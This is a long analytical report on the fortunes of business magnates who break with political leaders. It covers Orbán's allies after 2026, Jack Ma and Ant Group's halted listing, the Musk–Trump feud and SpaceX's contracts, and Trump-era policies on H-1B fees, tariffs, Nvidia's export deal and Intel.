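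Although the research centre CRCB openly calls Orbán's government a kleptocracy, its comparison over time is useful. It tracked companies linked to 13 people in or close to the regime and found that before 2010 they won public contracts about as often as other companies. Any advantage they had later therefore seems to have come from Orbán being in power, and they could lose it if he leaves office.

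*Life after Orban*, an August Reuters report by Szakacs and Kahn, found that shares in four companies seen as close to Orban had fallen sharply while the rest of the Budapest market rose. The four were Mészáros's conglomerate Opus Global, the bank MBH, the property company Appeninn and the telecoms company 4iG, which denies that it benefited from favouritism. Indonesian investors had similarly marked down companies close to Suharto just from hearing that he was ill. Hungary's new government also suspended a motorway project and told Duna Aszfalt to repay the money it had received for it.

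Mészáros has had a bad but not ruinous year. *Kilőtt a Mészáros-cégek forgalma a tőzsdén* (Haász, 2026) reported that one of his companies' bonds fell to junk status in August. The state also excluded his electricity company from a tender, possibly because private equity funds concealed some of its owners, according to *Mészáros Lőrincék kizárása* (Haász and Windisch, 2026). But another of his companies had just won a railway tender under the new government, and a minister took some criticism for it.

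Mészáros also had to return 150 million Czech crowns to the state, according to Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026). That is about 0.14 percent of his fortune, which the article puts at 107 billion crowns. In October he bought another 7.4 million Opus shares, raising his voting stake to just over a quarter. Népszava's *Nőtt Mészáros Lőrinc részesedése az OPUS GLOBAL Nyrt.-ben* (2026) remarked that the change of government did not seem to have troubled him.

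The larger threat to him is the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which parliament set up in July. CMS's *Hungary adopts Act on National Asset Recovery Protection and amends Fundamental Law* reports that the office can investigate, prosecute and sue to recover assets, and that it has its own article in the constitution. It will have plenty to investigate. *Elszámoltatás* (Thurzó, 2026) reports that Transparency International has filed a criminal complaint about HUF 281 billion of state investments in the businesses of Orbán's allies. The organisation also says that the state lost HUF 50 billion by selling a 5 percent stake in MBH to Mészáros's side at half price, according to Népszava's *Transparency International* (2026).

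But the office's head, the political scientist Anna Unger, told parliament that it would be foolish to expect final verdicts in any major case within her six-year term. DW's *Hungary begins hunt for corrupt regime's billions* (2026) reported that Robert Puzser, a popular commentator, called her statement "devastating". Magyar had estimated that around €60 billion had been stolen or diverted.

Owners can use the delay to shield their assets. Orbán's son-in-law, István Tiborcz, restructured a HUF 100 billion portfolio of offices in Belgrade before the election, and the Hungarian state can now hardly reach it, according to Portfolio.hu's *Kicselezhette az államot a volt miniszterelnök veje* (2026). The most striking seizure so far came in a bribery case involving a former minister, Miklós Seszták, rather than a businessman. Budapest Business Journal's *Billions Hidden in Homes and Buried in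 Forest Seized* (2026) reported that investigators found billions of forints in cash, some of it buried in a forest.

Eight months is too short to judge the outcome. So far, Orbán's allies have lost contracts, market value and influence, but the richest have kept most of their property, partly because independent courts protect even people who benefited from weakening other institutions. Their employees have less protection. The Mészáros Group said that Magyar's comments had created uncertainty among its staff, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Meszaros Group denies TV2 sale reports*. The company had an interest in saying this, but people who work for a builder with no contracts do have reason to worry.

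### Ant's cancelled listing

Hundreds of millions of people used Jack Ma's Alibaba shops and Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's sister company, Ant Group. Ma did not finance Xi Jinping's rise or make his fortune from state construction contracts. He was therefore more like an American technology founder than Simicska was, although voters could not remove China's government.

On 24 October 2020, at a financial conference in Shanghai, Ma said that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops because they lent only against collateral. He also dismissed the international rules on bank capital as the work of an old people's club. Ant was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of more than $300 billion. It planned to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering until then. On 2 November, four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The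 next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

The government said it was acting against financial risk, and it had a good case. Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. Banks held most of the rest. Ant earned fees when it arranged a loan and lost little if the borrower defaulted, so it had a reason to lend too freely, as American mortgage brokers did before 2008. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Regulators can't have invented all of this in nine days to punish a speech, and separate rules for financial holding companies had already taken effect on 1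 November.

The monopoly case against Alibaba was also substantial. The company had pressed merchants to sell only on its platform, and in April 2021 the competition regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). This was 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. A Beijing court later awarded a rival, JD.com, 1 billion yuan over the same practice. American and European regulators were also pursuing large technology companies at the time.

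The timing is harder to defend, because the securities regulator had approved Ant's offering only days before the speech and could have insisted on safer lending before investors placed their orders. Most likely, officials had long wanted to restrain Ant, and Ma's speech removed whatever political protection he had.

Regulators then made Ant restructure as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. He kept his economic interest, although it was worth much less. That July, Ant paid a fine of 7.1 billion yuan (almost $1 billion) and offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the valuation investors had expected in 2020.

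### Shareholders, staff and start-ups

Ma remained a billionaire, but other people suffered much of the harm. Alibaba's shares fell by about four fifths between October 2020 and October 2022. Its workforce shrank from about 255,000 in March 2022 to about 205,000 two years later. Pandemic lockdowns, a weak economy and new competitors account for some of both declines, so neither can be attributed entirely to Ma's speech or to the regulators.

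Some of the worst-hit employees worked for founders who had not offended anyone. In July 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, partly to reduce the burden on families. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to the data company IT Juzi. These figures exaggerate the damage, because databases of this kind often add young companies late and the decline started before Ma spoke. American investors were also withdrawing for separate political reasons. Still, venture capitalists need to believe that a successful company will be able to list its shares, and what would have been the largest listing in history was called off two days before it was due.

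### A seat in the front row

Ma largely vanished from public view for three months after the speech and later spent long periods abroad, including in Japan. On 17 February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and Xi shook his hand. The founders of the AI company DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree also attended. Xi told the guests that it was a good time for private business to show what it could do. A law to protect and promote the private sector took effect in May.

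The government had changed its mind about technology companies because it needed growth and a response to American restrictions on chips. But Ma did not regain control of Ant, and his seat at the meeting depended on Xi's favour, which Xi could withdraw.

Chinese AI founders now have the government's support, but they are finding that this makes it harder to leave the country. Less than two weeks after the meeting, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips.

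The company behind Manus, an AI agent, went further than most in trying to leave China. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China, even though the company was now based in Singapore. In April, the Chinese government prohibited the sale.

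In October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The controls would exempt technology that companies had already published openly. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. The controls alone don't show that Beijing is turning against tech founders, since Washington restricts exports of advanced chips for comparable reasons. But they would make it harder for a founder who loses favour to sell his company abroad or move its technology there.

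### Speed, exit and the way back

Orbán's government needed more than three years to break Simicska. It had to use separate measures, such as taxes and licences, some of them unlawful, and an election could have stopped it. The Chinese authorities stopped Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech, and no court or opposition party could delay them. Magyar's government is slower than either because it has promised to prove its cases.

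Dependence on the state mattered as much as speed. Közgép and Balásy's companies lost nearly everything when officials stopped buying from them. Alibaba kept its private customers throughout the crackdown and survived Ma's disgrace, which is probably why it was still valuable enough for Xi to want him back. Those customers couldn't protect Ma's control of Ant, however.

Simicska had less to come back to than Ma did. In 2015 he predicted that Orbán's circle would go to prison once it lost power. Orbán lost power only in 2026, long after Simicska's companies had passed to Mészáros.

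## Elon Musk and Donald Trump

Elon Musk broke publicly with Donald Trump in June 2025, and sixteen months later Trump gave him the highest US award for science. Lajos Simicska, who broke just as publicly with Viktor Orbán in February 2015, had lost all his companies by September 2018.

Musk did more than any other technology executive to get Trump elected. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and became his campaign's biggest donor. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) put his contributions to Republicans in that election at $300 million, while CNBC put them at more than $290 million.

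After the inauguration, Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that cut federal jobs and agencies. He worked from a small office in the White House complex and attended cabinet meetings. During the campaign he had talked of saving $2 trillion, but federal spending rose in 2025. OSW concludes that his attempt to take an active part in government was unsuccessful.

Musk kept running his companies while he held the post. In April 2025, the Pentagon awarded $13.5 billion in launch contracts to three companies, according to Fidelity's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*. SpaceX got 28 launches, a little over half, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin got seven. SpaceX would probably have done well under any president, because its Falcon 9 rocket flew far more often than its competitors' rockets.

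Musk left the government at the end of May. Trump gave him a friendly send-off in the Oval Office on 30 May, but the next day he withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk, to run NASA. By then Musk was attacking Trump's tax and spending bill, which he said would increase the deficit. The bill would also end the tax credit for electric car buyers.

### The quarrel

On 5 June 2025, Trump said he was "very disappointed" by Musk's criticism of the Republican tax bill. Transport Topics' *Tesla Plunges After Trump-Musk Conflict Erupts* reported that Musk replied that Trump would have lost the election without him. Value The Markets' *Tesla stock plunges as Musk's feud with Trump over GOP tax bill* reported that Trump then wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon’s Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk answered that SpaceX would start decommissioning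 Dragon, the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He also alleged that Trump had ties to the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Musk dropped the Dragon threat that same evening, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off. Six days later he said he regretted some of his posts. But the quarrel resumed when Congress passed the bill. Trump talked about deporting Musk, who was born in South Africa and is an American citizen. On 5 July, the day after Trump signed the bill, Musk announced a new party, the "America Party", with which he wanted to win a few close congressional races.

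### What each could do to the other

The Washington Post counted $38 billion in public contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits for Musk's companies over the years, in an article that the U.S. Congress (2025) included in a hearing record. Nearly two thirds of the money dated from the previous five years. Federal and local governments committed at least $6.3 billion to them in 2024.

Two days after the quarrel, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote to the acting national security adviser to ask what the government would do if SpaceX stopped work. The table combines contract figures from her letter, The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*, and Space Odyssey Hub, a website that compiles such figures.

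| Service from SpaceX | Federal contracts | Alternatives in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights to the space station | About $5 billion | No other American spacecraft could carry astronauts there and back |
| Military and spy satellite launches | 28 launches in the April 2025 awards | Two competitors that launched far less often |
| Starshield, a military version of the Starlink satellite network | $1.8 billion classified contract from 2021 | Older operators with much smaller networks |
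| Lander for NASA's Moon missions | $4.04 billion | A Blue Origin lander planned for a later mission |
| Craft to bring down the space station when it retires | $843 million | None under contract |

The government can end these contracts at any time, without notice, and can declare SpaceX ineligible for new ones. It could also hurt the company through regulation, because SpaceX needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). SpaceX explained in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, that its new rocket, Starship, can't return to its launch site without an FAA waiver. After several failed test flights, SpaceX also needed the FAA's agreement before it could fly Starship again. An official could do a lot of damage by delaying such approvals,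 and it would be hard to prove that he was acting on the president's wishes.

Tesla, Musk's car company, also depended on regulators. Federal officials were investigating its self-driving software, according to Just Auto's *Tesla loses $150bn in market value amid Trump-Musk feud* (2025). Musk had staked the company's future on driverless taxis and wanted a single federal approval process to replace differing state rules. According to Profit's *Trump-Musk row slams Tesla shares, $150 billion in market value wiped out*, Ross Gerber, who runs an investment firm that owned Tesla shares, warned that the feud could put that federal process at risk and bring more investigations.

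Musk could do at least as much harm to the government. In 2025, SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security launches and all five American crew and cargo missions to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) estimates that SpaceX made about 52 percent of the world's orbital launches that year. When Musk made his threat, four people on the station were due to return in a Dragon. He also owned X and had enough money to fund challengers to Republican members of Congress.

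However, carrying out the Dragon threat would have put SpaceX in breach of contract and given Trump a reason to take control of it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser from the populist wing that had already fought Musk over visas for skilled workers, urged Trump to do so under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Warren pointed out that another law allows the government to use a company's patents without a licence. So the government could in principle have kept SpaceX's rockets and got rid of Musk.

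### Why Trump kept the contracts

Trump's officials looked into carrying out his threat. On 9 June, an official at the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in a "scorecard" on SpaceX. The agencies had to list each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* reported that the White House wanted the information in case it decided to retaliate. Pentagon officials also considered giving SpaceX a smaller part in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system.

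Selectorate theory predicts that a leader will consider how easily he can replace a supporter. In this case, officials used a form to assess whether SpaceX could be replaced. They concluded that most of SpaceX's contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). The space analyst Todd Harrison explained that other launch companies lacked the capacity to take over the work. On 24 July, Trump denied that he meant to destroy Musk's companies by taking away their subsidies and said he wanted them to thrive. By May 2026, the government had not cancelled any of SpaceX's contracts, according to Space Odyssey Hub.

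Unnamed officials described the review to The Wall Street Journal. Even if most of the contracts were too important to cut, their account doesn't explain why Trump left the others alone. He may have lost interest, or wanted Musk's money for the next election. Cancelling a contract out of spite would also have risked a lawsuit.

Trump went ahead with the bill, and the tax credit for electric cars ended on 30 September 2025. This hurt Tesla, but Trump had planned it before the quarrel. McDonnell (2025) noted in *Trump has Tesla painted into a corner* that Trump had never supported electric vehicles. In October 2025, NASA's acting head said he would open the first Moon landing contract to SpaceX's competitors. He blamed delays to Starship, which were real.

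Musk didn't carry out any of his main threats either. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that he was putting the America Party aside to focus on his companies and stay on good terms with Vice President JD Vance. He later resumed funding Republicans.

### The way back

The two men shook hands in September 2025 at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk. In November, Musk attended a White House dinner and Trump again nominated Isaacman to lead NASA. The Senate confirmed him in December.

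By May 2026, Musk was travelling to China in Trump's business delegation. That month, the FCC approved SpaceX's purchase of valuable spectrum from EchoStar. O'Kane's *SpaceX secures $6.45 billion in Space Force contracts ahead of upcoming IPO* reports that the Space Force also awarded the company contracts worth that amount. The larger contract, worth $4.16 billion, was for Golden Dome satellites. Officials had discussed whether to cut SpaceX's part in that programme a year earlier.

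Musk attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026 and took part in talks on AI at the White House shortly afterwards. On 8 October, Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science and called him a "national treasure", according to eNCA's *Trump gives 'national treasure' Musk top US medal* (2026). The two men largely avoided eye contact. PBS News' *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science* (2026) lists three other recipients: Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Michael Dell of Dell Technologies and Satya Nadella of Microsoft received a separate medal for technology.

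The medal shows that Musk was back in favour, but it gives him no protection. Trump gave up nothing by awarding it, and five other executives received medals from him at the same ceremony. The Golden Dome contract is much better evidence that Trump's government was willing to do business with Musk again.

Musk also made most of the concessions. The bill he had called ruinous became law, and he abandoned the party he had started and resumed donating to Republicans. The reconciliation fits Rothkopf's point about personal loyalty fairly well. Musk could oppose the president without losing his companies, but he later stopped doing so.

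### What Tesla's shareholders lost

Investors reacted to the quarrel within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent on 5 June 2025, and the company lost $152 billion in market value, its biggest one-day loss (Ivanova, 2025, *Tesla loses $152 billion in market cap after Musk-Trump spat*). Musk owned no more than about a fifth of the company, so other shareholders bore about $120 billion or more of the loss.

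SpaceX held most of the federal contracts that Trump was threatening, but its shares were not yet publicly traded. Investors worried about Musk's businesses could sell Tesla shares instead. Tesla had its own problems with regulators and nothing like SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft to bargain with. The government's need for SpaceX's rockets therefore protected Musk much better than it protected people who owned only Tesla shares.

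The loss was temporary for shareholders who didn't sell in June. The shares had risen sharply in the previous two months, so part of the fall only reversed that gain. They dropped about 7 percent on the first trading day after Musk announced his political party, but ended 2025 about a third higher than on the day before the quarrel.

### What Tesla lost in sales

Musk's alliance with Trump may have hurt Tesla more than their quarrel did. Tesla's best customers were Democrats, and in NBC polls the share of Democrats who viewed Musk negatively rose from 28 percent in August 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025.

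Gillingham and colleagues estimated how many sales Tesla lost because of Musk's politics. They used monthly registrations of electric and hybrid cars in every American county from March 2020 to April 2025, and compared counties by how many people voted Democratic. They treated October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter (now X), as the point when his politics began to affect buyers.

Before then, Tesla was gaining ground in Democratic counties. The gap in monthly Tesla registrations between a hypothetical county where everyone voted Democratic and one where everyone voted Republican grew by about 0.15 per 10,000 vehicles every month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month, a change of roughly 0.2. By April 2025, 30 months later, the all-Democratic county was therefore registering about six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the earlier trend would have predicted.

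By this method, Tesla lost about 1.02 million sales in the United States over the period, equal to 67 percent of what it actually sold. Gillingham and colleagues then compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. This second method did not assume that the old trend would continue, but it assumed that every buyer who gave up on Tesla bought one of these other cars instead. It produced an estimated loss of 1.26 million sales, or 83 percent of actual sales. Competitors' sales were 17 to 22 percent higher as a result of Tesla's losses.

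Both methods assume that Musk did not change how many Teslas Republicans bought. In a 2025 poll, 3 percent of Republican voters said Musk was a reason to own or consider a Tesla, and 7 percent said he was a reason not to. Gillingham and colleagues calculated that allowing for such effects would change their estimates by less than a tenth.

Industry analysts were sceptical of the total. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) pointed out that Tesla's American sales had peaked at about 671,000 in 2023, so an extra million in two and a half years would have been an enormous increase. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built the cars.

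The California figures suggest that the analysts are at least partly right. Using the first method, the study estimates that without Musk's politics, Californians would have bought 139,700 more zero-emission vehicles in the first quarter of 2025. They bought about 96,000, counting all makes. Together, these would be well over half of the state's new cars, which is hard to believe. Tesla also had an ageing range of cars, and its most eager customers already owned a Tesla. Many of them lived in Democratic areas, so the study may attribute to Musk's politics some sales that Tesla would have lost anyway.

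The study is still good evidence that Musk's politics drove away many customers, because the trend in Democratic counties reversed for Tesla but not for other electric and hybrid cars. But it doesn't isolate the effect of his alliance with Trump. If the loss grew steadily, as the first method assumes, about half of it came before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024. The second method, however, shows the decline speeding up in late 2024, when Musk became closely linked with Trump's campaign. The data end before the two men fell out.

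Tesla's investors had seen the danger by early 2025, when they pleaded with Musk to step back from DOGE and pay more attention to the company (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's worldwide deliveries fell about 9 percent in 2025, to 1.64 million, even though Americans rushed to buy before the tax credit expired. Its share price rose that year because investors were betting on driverless taxis and robots, and that bet made them more dependent on federal rules.

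Libertarians who had hoped for a smaller state were disappointed too. Musk's rocket company gave him no influence over the vote on the bill he opposed, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

### SpaceX after the break

SpaceX's owners did much better than Tesla's customers or libertarian voters. Sacra valued the company at $350 billion before the quarrel, and PitchBook valued it at $1.25 trillion in early 2026. About $250 billion of the increase came from a merger with xAI, Musk's AI company. In May, SpaceX sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion for its stock market listing, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). By October, eNCA was calling Musk a trillionaire.

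Investors were paying for expected growth, since SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025. Its Starlink business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, but its AI business lost $6.4 billion.

Federal agencies accounted for 25.2 percent of SpaceX's revenue in 2023, 24.2 percent in 2024 and 20.9 percent in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The government's spending still rose from about $3.4 billion to $3.9 billion in 2025, the year of Musk's quarrel with Trump, so the smaller share is not a sign of punishment. The share fell because sales to Starlink's private customers grew faster, and total revenue rose by a third. Those customers would have helped SpaceX survive a cancelled contract, though Starlink would still have needed its licences.

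SpaceX's new shareholders would take on risks that Tesla's shareholders have already faced. Musk would control 85 percent of the votes, according to Semafor, so they could not stop him from starting another fight. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in 2024 because of a dispute with X, which was then a separate company. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that this could happen again and that foreign customers might avoid a company they see as close to the American government.

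### Why Musk survived

SpaceX kept its contracts because no other company could fly the missions, whereas other road builders could easily replace Simicska's construction company, Közgép. This difference fits selectorate theory, and so does the fact that Trump threatened Musk despite Musk's record donations.

Making an essential product does not always protect an executive. Russia needed Yukos's oil, but Rosneft could pump it without Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Trump would have found it harder to separate Musk from SpaceX. The company told investors that losing Musk could significantly disrupt its management, and he could have fought a seizure in court. Trump never tried to take the company, so this case cannot show how much the government's need for SpaceX's rockets protected Musk and how much the law did.

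Musk dropped his threat within hours, and Trump's officials gave up on theirs within about six weeks. SpaceX's lead over its competitors protects Musk only while it lasts. A president who wanted to be rid of him could spend several years paying those competitors to build rockets and spacecraft, then cancel SpaceX's contracts once the replacements were ready.

In Musk's case, the episode counts against the claim that a backer who breaks with a leader is ruined. It gives little reassurance to the venture capitalists and crypto investors who backed Trump, since they have no equivalent of the Dragon spacecraft. It also supports the warning about followers, because Tesla's shareholders bore the consequences of an alliance and a quarrel they could not control.

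Musk is now more exposed to Trump's opponents than he was during their quarrel. SpaceX told investors that its treatment by the government may depend on which party controls Congress or the presidency. Democrats plan to investigate his federal business after they take over Congress in January 2027, according to iNews24. Like Republicans, they will need his rockets, but his donations to Republicans give them no reason to favor him.

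## Visa fees, tariffs and state shareholdings in the United States

The tax law that set Elon Musk against Donald Trump was good for most technology companies. Trump's 2017 tax law had required American companies, starting in 2022, to deduct the cost of domestic research, including programmers' salaries, over five years. The new law, which he signed on 4 July 2025, let them deduct all of it at once. Suppose a startup takes in $1 million and spends it all on engineers. Under the old rule it could deduct only 10 percent in the first year, so it owed 21 percent tax on $900,000, or $189,000, although it had made no profit. Under the new law it owes no tax.

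### What the tech right got

Trump's government also dealt with most of the complaints that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had published in July 2024.

| What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| An end to case-by-case enforcement against crypto | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase in February 2025, and in July Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar |
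| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| No tax on unrealised gains | Trump never pursued one, and the July 2025 law raised a tax exemption for gains on startup shares from $10 million to $15 million |
| Banks to stop cutting off disfavoured startups | Trump signed an order against the practice in August 2025 |
| Freedom to sell startups to large companies | Regulators kept Biden's merger guidelines but let Google buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion |

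A crypto investor who backed Trump for these reasons alone did very well, but some of the gains are more secure than others. A later president can quickly revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, but would need Congress to undo the tax and stablecoin laws. Trump couldn't get AI companies a federal ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December he told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court instead, but a successor could tell it to stop.

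### The $100,000 visa

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a skilled foreigner for up to six years. Congress limits new visas for most private employers to a combined 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Technology companies use the visas heavily. In the 2024 fiscal year, 71 percent of approved petitions were for people born in India, according to *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year* (Jacob, 2026).

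Trump's coalition split over H-1B visas before he took office. On 22 December 2024 he named Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an adviser on AI. The far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked the appointment because Krishnan favoured more skilled immigration, and many of Trump's populist supporters joined in. Musk, who once held an H-1B, promised to "go to war" over the issue. Trump sided with him on 28 December and told the New York Post that he had always liked the visas.

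That victory lasted less than nine months. On 19 September 2025, Trump signed a proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer had paid $100,000. Employers had previously paid $960 to $7,595 per petition, according to a later court ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (Sorokin, 2026). The fee did not apply to renewals or, in general, to foreign students already in the United States, who receive many of the new visas. By September 2026, employers had paid it for just over 700 petitions, about $70 million in total, so most employers seem to have avoided hiring from abroad.

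The best-known executives did not oppose the $100,000 H-1B visa fee this time. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both spoke favorably of it in a television interview, and Reed Hastings of Netflix called it a great solution because it would reserve the visas for very valuable jobs. Their companies had less to lose than smaller employers did. A company with $100 billion in annual profit could pay the fee for 1,000 engineers with 0.1 percent of that profit, while a startup that has raised $3 million would spend almost 7 percent of it to bring in two. Large companies can also move jobs to other countries. Google's parent, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India, according to Pavithran in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*.

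American programmers may be better off if the fee reduces competition for their jobs. The proclamation accused employers of using the visas to hold down wages, and the conduct of some outsourcing companies supports the accusation. But the fee also gave officials a new favour to grant. Judge Leo Sorokin noted in his ruling that the secretary of homeland security could waive it for any person, company or industry if they thought this was in the national interest. An employer's costs could therefore depend on its relationship with the administration.

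Sorokin struck the fee down on 8 June 2026, holding that it was a tax Congress had not authorised, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. The fee briefly took effect again while an appeals court in Boston considered the government's request to suspend the ruling. The court refused on 24 July, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid*. The government cannot enforce the fee while its appeal continues, but Trump has extended the proclamation to September 2027.

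Courts may yet disagree over the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. The immigration law firm Fragomen reports that a judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025 and that the losing side has appealed. The judge ruled that immigration law lets a president impose any restriction on entry that he thinks appropriate. A third case is pending in California, according to NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again*.

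The administration is trying to get the money another way. Immigration law allows fees that recover the cost of running the system, and in August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a charge of $103,265 on that basis. It would apply to every new petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people already in the country. If employers still used all 85,000 places, they would pay about $8.8 billion a year, though many would surely stop applying. Officials are also considering a $100,000 fee for foreign graduates who want to work after their studies, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). That would hurt startups more than the original fee, because they hire many of these graduates.

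Libertarians outside the alliance have opposed these policies. In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) criticises the renewed fee and other new restrictions on skilled foreigners. But an independent court stopped the fee after the Democratic attorneys general of 20 states sued because their schools, universities and hospitals needed staff. This also helped startups, whose best-known investors had opposed these politicians.

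### Tariffs and the firms that got relief

Trump announced steep tariffs on almost every country on 2 April 2025, and nine days later his government exempted smartphones, computers and chips from most of them. This gave Tim Cook the relief he needed for Apple. It also helped every other importer of those products, however small, but a startup that imported motors or batteries for its robots still had to pay the tariffs.

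Access mattered more in August, when Trump said he would put a 100 percent tariff on chips but exempt companies that promised to build in the United States. Cook stood beside him, having just raised Apple's investment pledge to $600 billion and given him a glass plaque on a gold base. A small hardware company could not make a pledge of that size.

The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law behind the April tariffs did not authorise tariffs. By then importers had paid more than $130 billion in tariffs under that law. Trump replaced those tariffs the same day with a 10 percent tariff under another law, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling did not affect separate tariffs he had imposed on national security grounds.

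The businesses that won the tariff case included an educational toy company and a New York wine importer. Lawyers from the Liberty Justice Center, a free-market legal group, represented the importer and worked with Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor. By suing Trump, these libertarians did more to lower tariffs for everyone than the technology executives who had dined with him, although the executives got their own tariff relief ten months sooner.

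### Nvidia pays for a licence

In April 2025, the administration blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia, which had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules, had to write off $4.5 billion. In August, the government agreed to grant licences if Nvidia paid it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales, and the chipmaker AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

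Nvidia's agreement to pay the US Treasury for licences to export its chip to China had obvious legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licence applications. The agreement was also hard to justify as a security measure. Paying the Treasury doesn't make the chip less useful to China's army, and if the chip wouldn't help the army, Nvidia shouldn't have needed to pay.

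The deal brought in very little because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026, the US government put a 25 percent national security tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. These chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import duty, which is legally neater. At the end of September 2026, Trump was still citing the Nvidia money as a success.

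A court might object to this form too, but only if someone sued. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it wants the licences more than a refund.

### Intel gives up a tenth of itself

On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the struggling chipmaker Intel, resign immediately because of his investments in Chinese companies. The concern had some basis, because Cadence, the design software company Tan previously ran, had just pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university during his time there. Tan met Trump four days after the demand. On 22 August, Intel agreed to let the US government take a stake of about 10 percent, and Tan kept his job.

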